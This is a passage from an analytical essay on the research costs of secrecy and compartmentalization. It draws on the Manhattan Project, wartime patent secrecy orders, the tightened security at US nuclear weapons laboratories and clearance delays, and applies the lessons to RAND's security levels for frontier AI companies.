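The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Strict rules had divided US government research on uranium into compartments since 1940. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, applied these rules across a network of secret sites. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel from one site to another without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

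Groves wanted to keep the work secret from Germany and the Soviet Union, then an ally. He expected each person to understand their own part of the project thoroughly and know nothing beyond it, according to a passage from his memoir in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). He also thought compartments made the work more efficient, because people stuck to their own jobs instead of following their curiosity.

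Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, opposed dividing its research into compartments. He insisted on weekly colloquia and other exchanges because he thought the scientists could not solve hard problems without them. This exception applied only to the leading scientists at Los Alamos and only within the laboratory, while most of the Manhattan Project still worked in small compartments.

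Open discussion can save a lot of time, though not reliably. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls visiting the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory before Los Alamos was ready. His boss had told him to go to every group and learn its problems in detail. In one group he suggested a different method, and within half an hour his host had solved a problem that had occupied the group for three months. In other groups, he says, people worked hard to explain their problems and got nothing in return.

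Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, complained that secrecy within the project had delayed the bomb. His complaint deserves some weight because he had favored secrecy earlier and wanted the bomb soon. When he and Enrico Fermi began to study nuclear fission at Columbia University, Szilard wanted to keep the results quiet, though Fermi disagreed. In January 1944 Szilard urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the research before the Army took over, to speed up the work, according to the biographical essay *Leo Szilard*. But he was hardly a neutral judge of Groves's methods. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves's dislike of him as longstanding, and Szilard could not know how fast a more open project would have gone.

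Groves later testified that anyone who expected something to delay the project's completion by even one day had a duty to telephone him directly. But a worker's duty extended to completion only "insofar as he understood it," and most of the workforce did not know what the project was for. A plant worker could report a late delivery of pipes, but not that his plant was working on the wrong problem.

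### The danger at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Staff there kept making mistakes in measuring how much they had, even though Los Alamos had sent them instructions. The Army wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what the staff were doing. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

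The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and had concluded that the Oak Ridge plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, so a solution in water needs perhaps a hundredth as much uranium to start a reaction that could kill everyone nearby. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this but didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the staff who stored it had never heard of the effect.

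Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. An officer told Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant unless the staff learned the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain everything. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers started to redesign the plant.

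Permission took five minutes once somebody asked for it, but nobody at Oak Ridge had a reason to ask. Segrè noticed the danger on a trip he had made for another purpose. Speeding up a company's approvals doesn't help people who don't know they need approval.

The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. The details come from a talk he gave about thirty years later, and he may have embellished them because he liked telling a good story.

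### The computing group

Feynman's other example took place inside Los Alamos, where openness did not extend to everyone. A group of young soldiers with engineering ability operated punched-card machines that calculated how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had not told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They finished nine problems in the next three months, working at nine times the earlier rate.

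Several other things changed at about the same time. Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system but had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he supervised nobody. The soldiers began to work at night. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors. That method alone could account for a factor of two or three. The remaining factor of 3 to 4.5 would include the effects of the night work and the new boss as well as the explanation.

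These causes can't be fully separated, because Feynman says the explanation led the soldiers to work nights and invent improvements. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Near the end of the war, a colleague put the group's output at nearly two problems a month, about six times the original rate.

A rush job shortly before the first bomb test is better evidence that understanding helped. The group used to go back and repeat the work when a card had a wrong number. The soldiers noticed that a mistake on card 39 of a 50-card deck at first affected only the cards next to it and spread a little further with each cycle. They took about ten cards around the mistake and ran them separately. The small deck moved through the machines faster than the full one, so they could correct the error without stopping the main calculation. They could hardly have thought of this without understanding what the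 cards represented.

Groves held that people should thoroughly understand their part of the work, but the Army had not explained even that to these soldiers. Their story is therefore evidence against a more extreme kind of secrecy than the one Groves described. Researchers at a frontier developer would at least know that they were training an AI model. The soldiers were more like a junior engineer who receives a list of required features but isn't told who will use them.

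### What a successful project can show

The Manhattan Project's success does not show whether its compartments helped or hindered the work. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Los Alamos designed and built its weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years, and that later histories gave much of the credit to the scientists. Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquia could each have contributed to that result.

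The Manhattan Project's success proves that a huge research project can work with strict compartments. It doesn't show how much the compartments hindered the work, because nobody ran a second project without them. The project spent nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 money, so it could afford a lot of wasted work. A smaller program under the same rules might have failed, and few people would have heard of it. A list of famous secret successes would also omit cases where secrecy did harm. Before the First World War, secrecy apparently contributed to the British Navy's bad choice of equipment, and the Navy suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

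Groves's argument about focus is more convincing for plant operators than for researchers. Someone who watches a dial and turns a knob may do it just as well without knowing any physics, and a manager can decide in advance what that person needs to know. A manager often can't do this for a researcher, because nobody knows yet which facts will matter.

Openness at Los Alamos also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. Smaller compartments might have reduced what he could give away, though a physicist in his position needed to know a good deal about the bomb to do his job.

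### Secrecy orders on wartime inventions

Measuring how much secrecy hinders research requires comparing secret research with similar open research. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found both kinds in US patent records. From July 1940 the patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and from 1941 those who disobeyed could be imprisoned. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials lifted some early, but most stayed in force until a general order ended them on November 30, 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications placed under these orders. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after the war.

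Officials tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so the secret patents later received more citations than ordinary ones, and a simple comparison would suggest that secrecy helped. Gross therefore relied on differences in how long patents stayed secret. Most of the orders ended on one date, so an order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while one from 1945 lasted only months. He compared each secret patent with ordinary patents from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the secret ones did relatively worse the longer they had stayed secret.

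Among inventors who were not working for the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940, relative to ordinary patents. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that some other feature of sensitive inventions explains the result.

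The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and it faded for later ones. Inventors evidently took up the ideas once they could read about them, but some of the work that would have followed in the meantime never appeared. Secrecy made no difference to how often inventors cited their own earlier patents. They could keep building on what they already knew, so only others lost out. Compartments inside a company might well have the same effect, with each team making steady progress on its own ideas but missing those of other teams.

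Gross found no detectable loss for contractors of the wartime research office, who could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This suggests that research suffers much less when people who know a secret can discuss it with each other, which is encouraging for a company that wants an isolated network without internal compartments. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may also explain the result, because it gave them a reason to keep developing a secret invention when others might have dropped it.

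Secrecy also affected what companies chose to work on. In the first five years after the war, a company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than one with hardly any secret applications there, relative to their patenting in the early 1930s. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among smaller companies and those without research contracts. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the effect, because large companies should then have reacted more than small ones.

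Citations are an imperfect measure of follow-on work. Patent examiners added most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but the later inventor may never have read the earlier patent. US patents also didn't list citations until 1947. Gross repeated the test with new technical words in patent titles and got similar results. The words are also evidence that the orders kept inventions secret, since words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

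Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the break in scientific exchange between the two sides of the First World War. They found that scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side published less in top journals. Like Gross, they measured the effect of knowledge not reaching outsiders, and neither study covers teams within one organization. The effect probably has the same direction inside a company, but its size could be quite different. Colleagues depend on each other's results more than strangers do, but they also have managers who can tell them when to talk.

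### RAND's scheme for AI companies

RAND's security levels for algorithmic insights range from ordinary discretion to separate buildings. To show how the levels differ, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through an imaginary AI company. One team has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use to produce an equally capable model. Dr. Chen, who works on training data in another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, to help her team decide which data to prioritize.

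| Level | Main rule | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | Informal need-to-know | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Named compartments with access lists, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring | The compartment's owner approves a summary that leaves out the techniques, and its transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
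| 4 | Separate encryption keys and few shared systems | Two people approve the summary, her copy carries a hidden marker, and the system tracks any document she bases on it |
| 5 | Separate buildings, and no staff shared between top compartments | An administrative office forwards her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device |

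At level 5, a researcher doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Anyone moving between top-level compartments needs a formal review and may have to wait through a cooling-off period before joining the new one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long each route takes. Level 2 might take Dr. Chen an afternoon. At level 5, at least four other people handle her request. The summary they send back is quite likely not to answer her question, because the people who write it have to guess what she needs without discussing her work with her. If it doesn't, she has to start again.

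Dr. Chen's request is also easy to make, because she knows that the recipe exists, which of its properties matters to her, and that another team can tell her about it. Staff at Oak Ridge knew none of the equivalent facts about neutrons. If the recipe's existence were secret too, she would choose her data without considering it and never realize she had missed anything.

At level 4, a company may give researchers slightly different versions of a training recipe or its settings, so that it can trace a leaked version to the person who received it. This could interfere with the research itself, because two researchers with different versions may get different results and spend days looking for a scientific reason. The company could avoid this by varying only the recipe's wording.

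The other problem is that an AI assistant able to read all of a company's code may reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn. A strict company would have to limit each assistant to the files its user is allowed to see. The assistant could then no longer tell a researcher that another team had already solved her problem, which is one of the more useful things an internal assistant could do.

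### A training project in three compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the ban on shared staff is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often have to combine insights from several areas. Suppose a company divides a training project among a data team, an architecture team that designs the model's structure, and an evaluation team that tests the model. The data team has found a promising collection of very long documents, and the architecture team has a new design that makes better use of long documents. The scores below are invented.

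| | Current design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Current data | 70 | 69 |
| New data | 69 | 76 |

The data team tests its documents with the current design, and the architecture team tests its design with the current data. Each change lowers the score by a point, so each team abandons its own, although the two changes together would have raised the score by six points. Neither team made a mistake or has anything to report, so a review of their work wouldn't reveal the failure.

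An open project might also miss the combination. If each team had 20 ideas, there would be 400 pairs to test, and no company would test them all. But someone from each team might mention long documents over lunch, and they would try that pair first.

Compartments could also make the teams repeat work. Suppose a few damaged files occasionally crash a training run. The data team finds them and deletes them from its own copy of the data. The architecture team, which still has the old copy, spends two weeks making its design more tolerant of bad files, which adds complexity that the final model doesn't need.

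The evaluation team has a good reason to keep its test questions from the other two, since a model trained on them can score well from memory. But if the questions are already somewhere in the training data, the data team can't recognize them and the evaluation team can't search the training data for them. The company would then mistake the high score for progress. A program with access to both collections could solve this by reporting only how much they overlap, without showing either team the other's material, but someone has to think of it in advance.

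Regular exchanges of summaries would catch some of these failures, but the staff time required rises quickly with the number of teams. Three teams form three pairs, and ten teams form 45. If each pair exchanges two summaries a week, and each summary takes three staff hours to write, approve and log, three teams spend 18 hours a week on them. Ten teams spend 270 hours, or nearly seven full-time jobs. Summaries may also take days to arrive. If each takes two working days, a question that needs three rounds takes six working days to settle, even if the teams could have settled it in ten minutes at a whiteboard.

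A company could instead let a few senior researchers see everything and look for connections. RAND's scheme leaves less room for such people as the security level rises. Level 4 is supposed to stop any single insider from obtaining a complete set of insights, and level 5 confines people in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment or a closely related group. Where researchers do have full access, every team will want their time, and their access will make them targets for spies.

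Researchers may also find security rules too inconvenient to follow. After the war, Frederic de Hoffmann decided which Los Alamos documents the government could release. He got tired of going to the guarded library, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his offices. Feynman guessed the combination, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*, and it opened all nine.

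The choice of boundaries probably matters more than the number of approvals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this choice to each company, but one of their examples separates new architectures from methods of processing training data, which would split the project above. Other examples, such as separating current abilities from future research directions, would do it less harm.

A company could also put the data, architecture and evaluation staff for one model in a single compartment and keep them apart from people working on the next model. This would be closer to Los Alamos, and the three teams could talk freely. But one well-placed spy could learn the whole recipe for that model, instead of only the third available in a compartment divided by specialty. Much of that recipe would probably go into the next model too, so the barrier between projects would protect less than it appears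 to. Researchers on the next model would also have to either receive the earlier team's methods or work them out again.

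## What stricter security did to staff at the US weapons laboratories

The US government owns three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and it tightened security at all of them in 1999 and 2000. The laboratories already had guarded buildings, vetted staff and separate classified networks, so their experience shows the effects of stricter rules in a closed organization, rather than the effects of isolating an open one. It is still useful to a frontier developer, which would also impose new rules on people who had joined under looser ones.

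Security at the laboratories tightened after US officials found evidence in 1998 suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired him in 1999. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. Meanwhile, a presidential advisory board had called the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, a "dysfunctional bureaucracy," according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). Congress then created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, to oversee the weapons work.

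### Polygraphs, foreign visitors and computer rules

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during a series of questions. Until March 1999, the Department of Energy used it only to investigate specific incidents. The department then also began to screen employees who were not under suspicion. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) traces how the program grew and shrank. The figure for late 2000 comes from AIP's *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000).

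| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening staff in high-risk programs | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes to add contractors with access to its most sensitive information | 3,000 |
| Fall 1999 | Congress orders a larger program | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a small program would be enough | 800 |
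| Late 2000 | Congress expands the program again | Up to 5,000 more |
| October 2006 | The department stops screening people without a specific cause | 2,000 to 2,500, down from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 |

In 1999 more than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the Department of Energy's polygraph tests (Saldarini, 1999, *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized*). Their scientific objection was sound. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (National Academies, 2002) summarizes a study, funded by the department, which concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for screening. The main problem is that spies are rare. If a laboratory tested 10,000 people, ten of them spies, a test that caught eight of the spies and flagged a tenth of the innocent would flag 999 innocent people. The law required the department to try to verify a test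 result before punishing anyone on that basis alone, but an innocent employee who was flagged could still expect an investigation.

The study warned that skilled employees might leave because they feared a false result. *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (Hoffman, 2000) reports that several scientists gave up weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999. A Sandia engineer told Hoffman that classified work was a choice, and that people would stop choosing it if the government made it threatening enough. Resignation figures could miss part of the loss because they do not count scientists who move to open research in the same laboratory.

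The new limits on foreigners mostly affected unclassified research. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the three laboratories' work was unclassified. In 1998 the laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors, including about 1,824 from countries the government considered sensitive, and their staff made about 5,799 official trips abroad. Under the new policy, intelligence agencies had to check the identities of certain visitors before the laboratories could admit them. The department aimed to complete each check within ten days, but by late 1999 they were taking far longer.

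The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* describes the effect on Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose work was entirely unclassified. A foreign scientist in his group left because he no longer felt comfortable there. Thompson had to withdraw a job offer to a postdoctoral researcher he had been trying to recruit for almost a year, and a joint project with Russian scientists was on hold indefinitely.

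The National Academies considered outside contact essential because the Energy Department's laboratories did only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development. A frontier AI developer probably does a much larger share of the work in its own field, so it may depend less on visitors. But the study also warned that most leading researchers would find life "behind the fence" unattractive, and that the laboratories recruited people for secret work partly by letting them do open research as well.

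The computer rules changed often and sometimes differed between groups. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Presumably, nobody could leave the machine unattended. A rule like this can stop an experiment even if it adds no approval or paperwork. Asking the staff how long their programs ran would have revealed the problem before the rule took effect.

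### Fear at Los Alamos

In May 2000 staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held sensitive nuclear information for a team that responds to nuclear terrorism. Six weeks later the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the guarded area but outside the vault. The energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the incident.

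Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, concluded that the Lee case, a wildfire and the hard-drive investigation had "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. They did not name the new security rules as a cause, and they did not measure productivity. FBI agents had put up crime-scene tape in the offices, and prosecutors were questioning employees before a grand jury. Some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers.

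Staff also called the rules inconsistent and often absurd. One summed up the policy as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Another said that scientists would do their best if the guidance was sensible and consistent. Baker and Hamilton supported further security measures, such as encrypted disks, bar codes and sign-out procedures for vaults, but they objected to treating mistakes as crimes and to writing rules without consulting the people who had to follow them.

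Fear of prosecution also made the secrets less safe, because a laboratory can't fix mistakes that staff are afraid to report. One employee said that officials had encouraged staff to report more violations and then gone after them when they did. Another had been willing to work with the security office a year earlier but now refused to talk to anyone.

John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, led a broader review by 19 scientists, defense experts and intelligence officials. He wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that many of the new measures were misguided or misapplied and had helped lower morale. The effects were worst at the weapons laboratories, but the Department of Energy also imposed the measures on laboratories that did little or no secret work.

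In its 2002 report, Hamre's Commission on Science and Security described damaged relations between scientists and security staff. It found no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant and nobody in security who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. The two sides disagreed about what needed protection and how much. Hamre wrote that security staff did not trust scientists without detailed rules, while scientists thought the rules served more to demonstrate compliance than to protect anything.

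The commission recommended making each laboratory's director responsible for both science and security, so that one person would answer for both leaks and delayed experiments. It also wanted stronger protection for the few most sensitive activities and less for everything else. Part of the burden came from an old paper-based system that took up scientists' time. Security budgets had grown, but almost none of the money went to replacing it. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations.

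At the department's unclassified laboratories, foreign students rose from 16 percent of total staff in 1996 to 19 percent in 2000, so contact with outside science did not collapse everywhere. However, most of that period came before the crackdown, and the figures do not cover the weapons laboratories.

### How many people left

Accounts of departures from Los Alamos seem to conflict. In August 2000 the laboratories' leaders told Congress that they were losing staff and struggling to hire top people (Fleck 2000, *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*). One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half of its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. But in December 2000 John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said that the overall rate of departures had not changed appreciably in five years (Route Fifty 2000, *Lab focuses on retaining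 staff*).

These statements can all be roughly true if the losses were concentrated in a few groups. Browne acknowledged that the laboratory had lost people in key areas such as computer science. In The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, a spokesman described "a real exodus" from the main computer-science group but attributed it to better-paid private-sector jobs. The technology boom was then at its height. HPCwire (2000) reported that when one person left Los Alamos, four colleagues left at the same time to join them.

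Browne thought that private-sector jobs and recent cuts to research and travel budgets had done as much as security to make people leave. Budget trouble also played a part at Livermore, where *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000) reports a claim that money, not fear of security measures, caused recent resignations. Laboratory managers had some reason to play down the effect of security in public, but they also had a reason to emphasize staff shortages to Congress, since they were asking it for money. In April, Browne (2001) told Congress that Los Alamos was struggling to keep and recruit qualified people and that its funding was too low.

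Hiring provides clearer evidence that distrust did harm. In September 2000 the Los Alamos spokesman said that the number and quality of applicants had not fallen overall, but more people were turning down offers. Acceptances of the best positions by Asians and Asian Americans had "virtually dried up." The polygraph and computer rules did not single out Asian Americans, so they alone can't explain why this group in particular stayed away. Lee's treatment is a much more likely reason. Two Asian-American groups organized a boycott of the laboratories over his treatment, and CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reports that the laboratories offered to change their hiring and promotion practices to end the boycott.

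The loss could have become serious because about 52 percent of doctoral students in US science and engineering programs were not US citizens, and many came from China and India. An AI company that depends on a similar pool could lose applicants if it treats one nationality as suspect, even if its written rules are the same for everyone.

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* found that all eight of the agency's weapons facilities kept the critically skilled workforce they needed from fiscal year 2000 through 2003, despite fears that staffing would collapse. The technology boom ended during those years, which probably made it easier to keep people. The finding also doesn't show whether the best scientists left or whether the laboratories had to hire their second choices. Still, it is the strongest evidence that the damage to morale did not lead to widespread departures.

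### The search for two disks that never existed

Los Alamos had another security crisis in July 2004, when two classified computer disks appeared to be missing. Managers were also dealing with a laser accident that had partially blinded a student. On July 16 the director suspended all work except what he considered critical. Thousands of employees had to leave their normal work to search for the disks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

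The disks had never existed. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet that listed the disks, but they had not taken an inventory. The laboratory's director later said the mystery might have ended quickly that summer if the sheet had been accurate. The laboratory fired both employees.

The suspension lasted about seven months for the most hazardous and sensitive work, but most people returned to their ordinary jobs much sooner. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities. They rated 341 as low risk, including office work and unclassified computing, and almost all of these had resumed by mid-August. Work with nuclear materials or classified disks mostly resumed between October and February. Some experiments that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005.

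Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown had cost $121 million, while the NNSA put the maximum at $370 million.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Los Alamos | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labor in research programs | 74 | 196 |
| Support, such as management and administration | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

Nearly half of the gap comes from how Los Alamos and the NNSA counted research staff who had partly returned to work. GAO gives the example of a unit that costs $10,000 a day in labor, with 90 percent of its work at low or moderate risk. Once that 90 percent had resumed, Los Alamos counted $1,000 a day as lost. The NNSA still counted the full $10,000, because it treated a unit as closed until all of its work had resumed.

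The rest of the gap comes from support costs. Los Alamos stopped counting managers and administrators once they were back at work, even if the research they supported had not resumed. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. The NNSA charged a full share of support costs to every unit it considered closed.

Both figures are estimates, because the laboratory did not record how employees spent their time. Some wrote papers or caught up on low-risk projects, which was useful but perhaps not the most important work. The 15 members of the board that approved restarts spent at least four months on that work, which the laboratory's estimate left out. The true cost was probably somewhat above $155 million and well below $370 million. Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, so $155 million was about four weeks of spending.

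Security accounted for only part of this cost. The reviews during the shutdown covered laser safety and hazardous materials as well as the protection of secrets, and reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. A company without explosives or plutonium would have much less to inspect, but it might struggle to limit a shutdown to a few activities if all of its research ran on one isolated network.

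Managers said most programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyze results. Some delays spread to other sites. Sandia could not make 300 neutron generators, a weapon component, because Los Alamos could not send it a necessary part. The Air Force could not tell Los Alamos about the recall of a part the laboratory was using in satellite sensors, which contributed to a four-month delay. Such delays might hurt a frontier developer more than the lost wages, since a rival could release a better model in the meantime.

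Los Alamos also made future mistakes less likely by keeping fewer disks. It had already cut its stock of classified disks and removable drives from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving data to secure networks. During the shutdown it reduced the number to 20,000 and put them in 20 central libraries, where specialists counted them every day. Scientists had to go through a library to get a disk, but they no longer had to guard and count their own. An isolated network can reduce some of the work of handling secrets, because data that stays on the network does not need a disk that someone has to track.

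GAO examined the shutdown's cost, its effect on programs and who should pay, but not how many people resigned because of it. Those resignations would also be hard to count, because the management of Los Alamos changed in June 2006. A consortium that included the engineering company Bechtel replaced the University of California, which had managed the laboratory for more than 60 years. The university remained part of the consortium. But staff had a new employer and had to consider what the change meant for their pensions, so a departure in 2005 or 2006 might have had little to do with the missing disks.

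### Distrust after the shutdown

A later National Research Council study found that the strained relationship had outlasted the crisis. According to Lab Manager, the study concluded that past security and safety problems at one laboratory had led to intrusive oversight and a "breakdown of trust" between the NNSA and all three laboratories. The committee warned that this threatened the quality of research. It distinguished the damage done by oversight from the effects of the contractor changes at Los Alamos and Livermore, which had been stressful and had added about $100 million in costs.

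Rules and distrust are hard to separate because each can lead to more of the other. Officials who don't trust scientists write more detailed rules and check more often, which makes scientists feel distrusted. But a company can influence this. It could introduce the same locked rooms and file checks without lie detectors, and it could respond to an honest report of a mistake by fixing the procedure instead of calling the police.

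### Why many scientists stayed

The same study found that scientists and engineers still appeared committed to their work and to the laboratories' main mission, maintaining US nuclear weapons. Many staff had chosen the job because they thought it mattered to the country, which also helps explain why questions about their loyalty hurt so much. One Los Alamos employee compared weapons design to a guild that takes a long time to build. A designer's most specialized skills are of little use to a private employer, so a designer who left would give up much of what he had learned.

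The laboratories also have machines that few other places can offer. Los Alamos had a facility that used X-rays to photograph mock weapons as they imploded. Scientists came from around the world to use the laboratory's high-strength magnets, and at the time of the shutdown Los Alamos was working on one that would be the largest in the world.

Government funding also provides some financial stability. Los Alamos kept receiving money during the 2004 shutdown, even while much of its most important work was stopped. Funding was less dependable for research that scientists proposed themselves, and Browne listed cuts to that money among the reasons people had left in 2000.

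A frontier developer can offer an important mission and more computing power than almost any university, but a rival may offer both with fewer restrictions. In this respect, AI researchers are more like the computer scientists who left Los Alamos for better-paid jobs than the weapons designers who signed a petition and mostly had nowhere else to do their work.

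## Security clearances and who can get one

Staff at the weapons laboratories already had security clearances when the rules tightened. A frontier developer that adopted RAND's level 5 for algorithmic insights would have to obtain clearances for many of its researchers, or put them through an equivalent check. New hires can wait eight months for a clearance, and some of the people a developer most wants to hire can't get one.

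### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person for a US security clearance, and the person's job must involve classified information. A contractor normally gets approval only if it has classified work to do for the government. Model weights are a company's own commercial secrets, so a developer can't sponsor its researchers simply to protect them. It would need a government contract that gave all of its researchers a reason to see classified information, or a change in the law.

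The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that asks for ten years of homes and jobs and for details of relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators reject about 3 percent of cases at this stage because of missing fingerprints, incomplete papers or similar faults, and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees vetting across the US government, has started to introduce a simpler form, but agencies collected only a few hundred copies in the spring of 2026.

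The investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Its staff check criminal, credit, school and employment records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

Officials then decide whether to trust the person, a step known as adjudication. DCSA makes 85 percent of these decisions (DCSA, 2025). The officials weigh 13 kinds of concern, from debt to foreign influence, against anything that makes each one less worrying. There is no passing score, so two applicants with similar histories can get different decisions.

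A favorable decision makes someone eligible for classified information up to a certain level. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a confidentiality agreement and need the information for a task. Compartmented intelligence and some military programs require a further approval, sometimes with a polygraph, so a researcher who has waited months for a top secret clearance may have to wait again to join a project.

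Vetting continues for as long as the person holds the clearance. People used to be reinvestigated about every five years, but DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. Automated systems now search criminal, financial and other records continuously and send an alert when something turns up. In *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director told Congress that the number of alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. An unresolved alert can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new project, and employers complain that they can't find out how long an alert will take to resolve.

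### Waiting times and the backlog

The figures for contractors' employees are the most relevant to a company. ClearanceJobs reported these averages for first-time clearances, which DCSA gave to an industry committee in 2026.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would remove less than half of the wait.

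These averages look worse than older ones partly because DCSA now counts every case, while earlier reports covered only the fastest 90 percent. Among the fastest 90 percent, contractors' employees waited an average of 227 days for a top secret clearance and 156 for a secret one in late 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Leaving out the slowest tenth can lower the average considerably. If 90 of 100 applicants waited an average of 200 days and the other ten waited 630, the overall average would be 243 days, but the old method would give 200. Applicants with relatives and former employers in several countries probably make up more than their share of the slow cases, because investigators have more to check. AI companies employ many such people.

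Government-wide figures are lower. For positions that need the deepest vetting, including those with top secret access, the fastest 90 percent of cases took an average of 148 days in early 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025. The target is 75 days. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) warns that these figures are a poor guide for contractors because they include a very large number of military recruits.

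The official numbers have also been unreliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies for mid-2024 and found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures were wrong, a third of them by at least 20 percent. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow the official guidance. As a result, much of what the government reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for later data.

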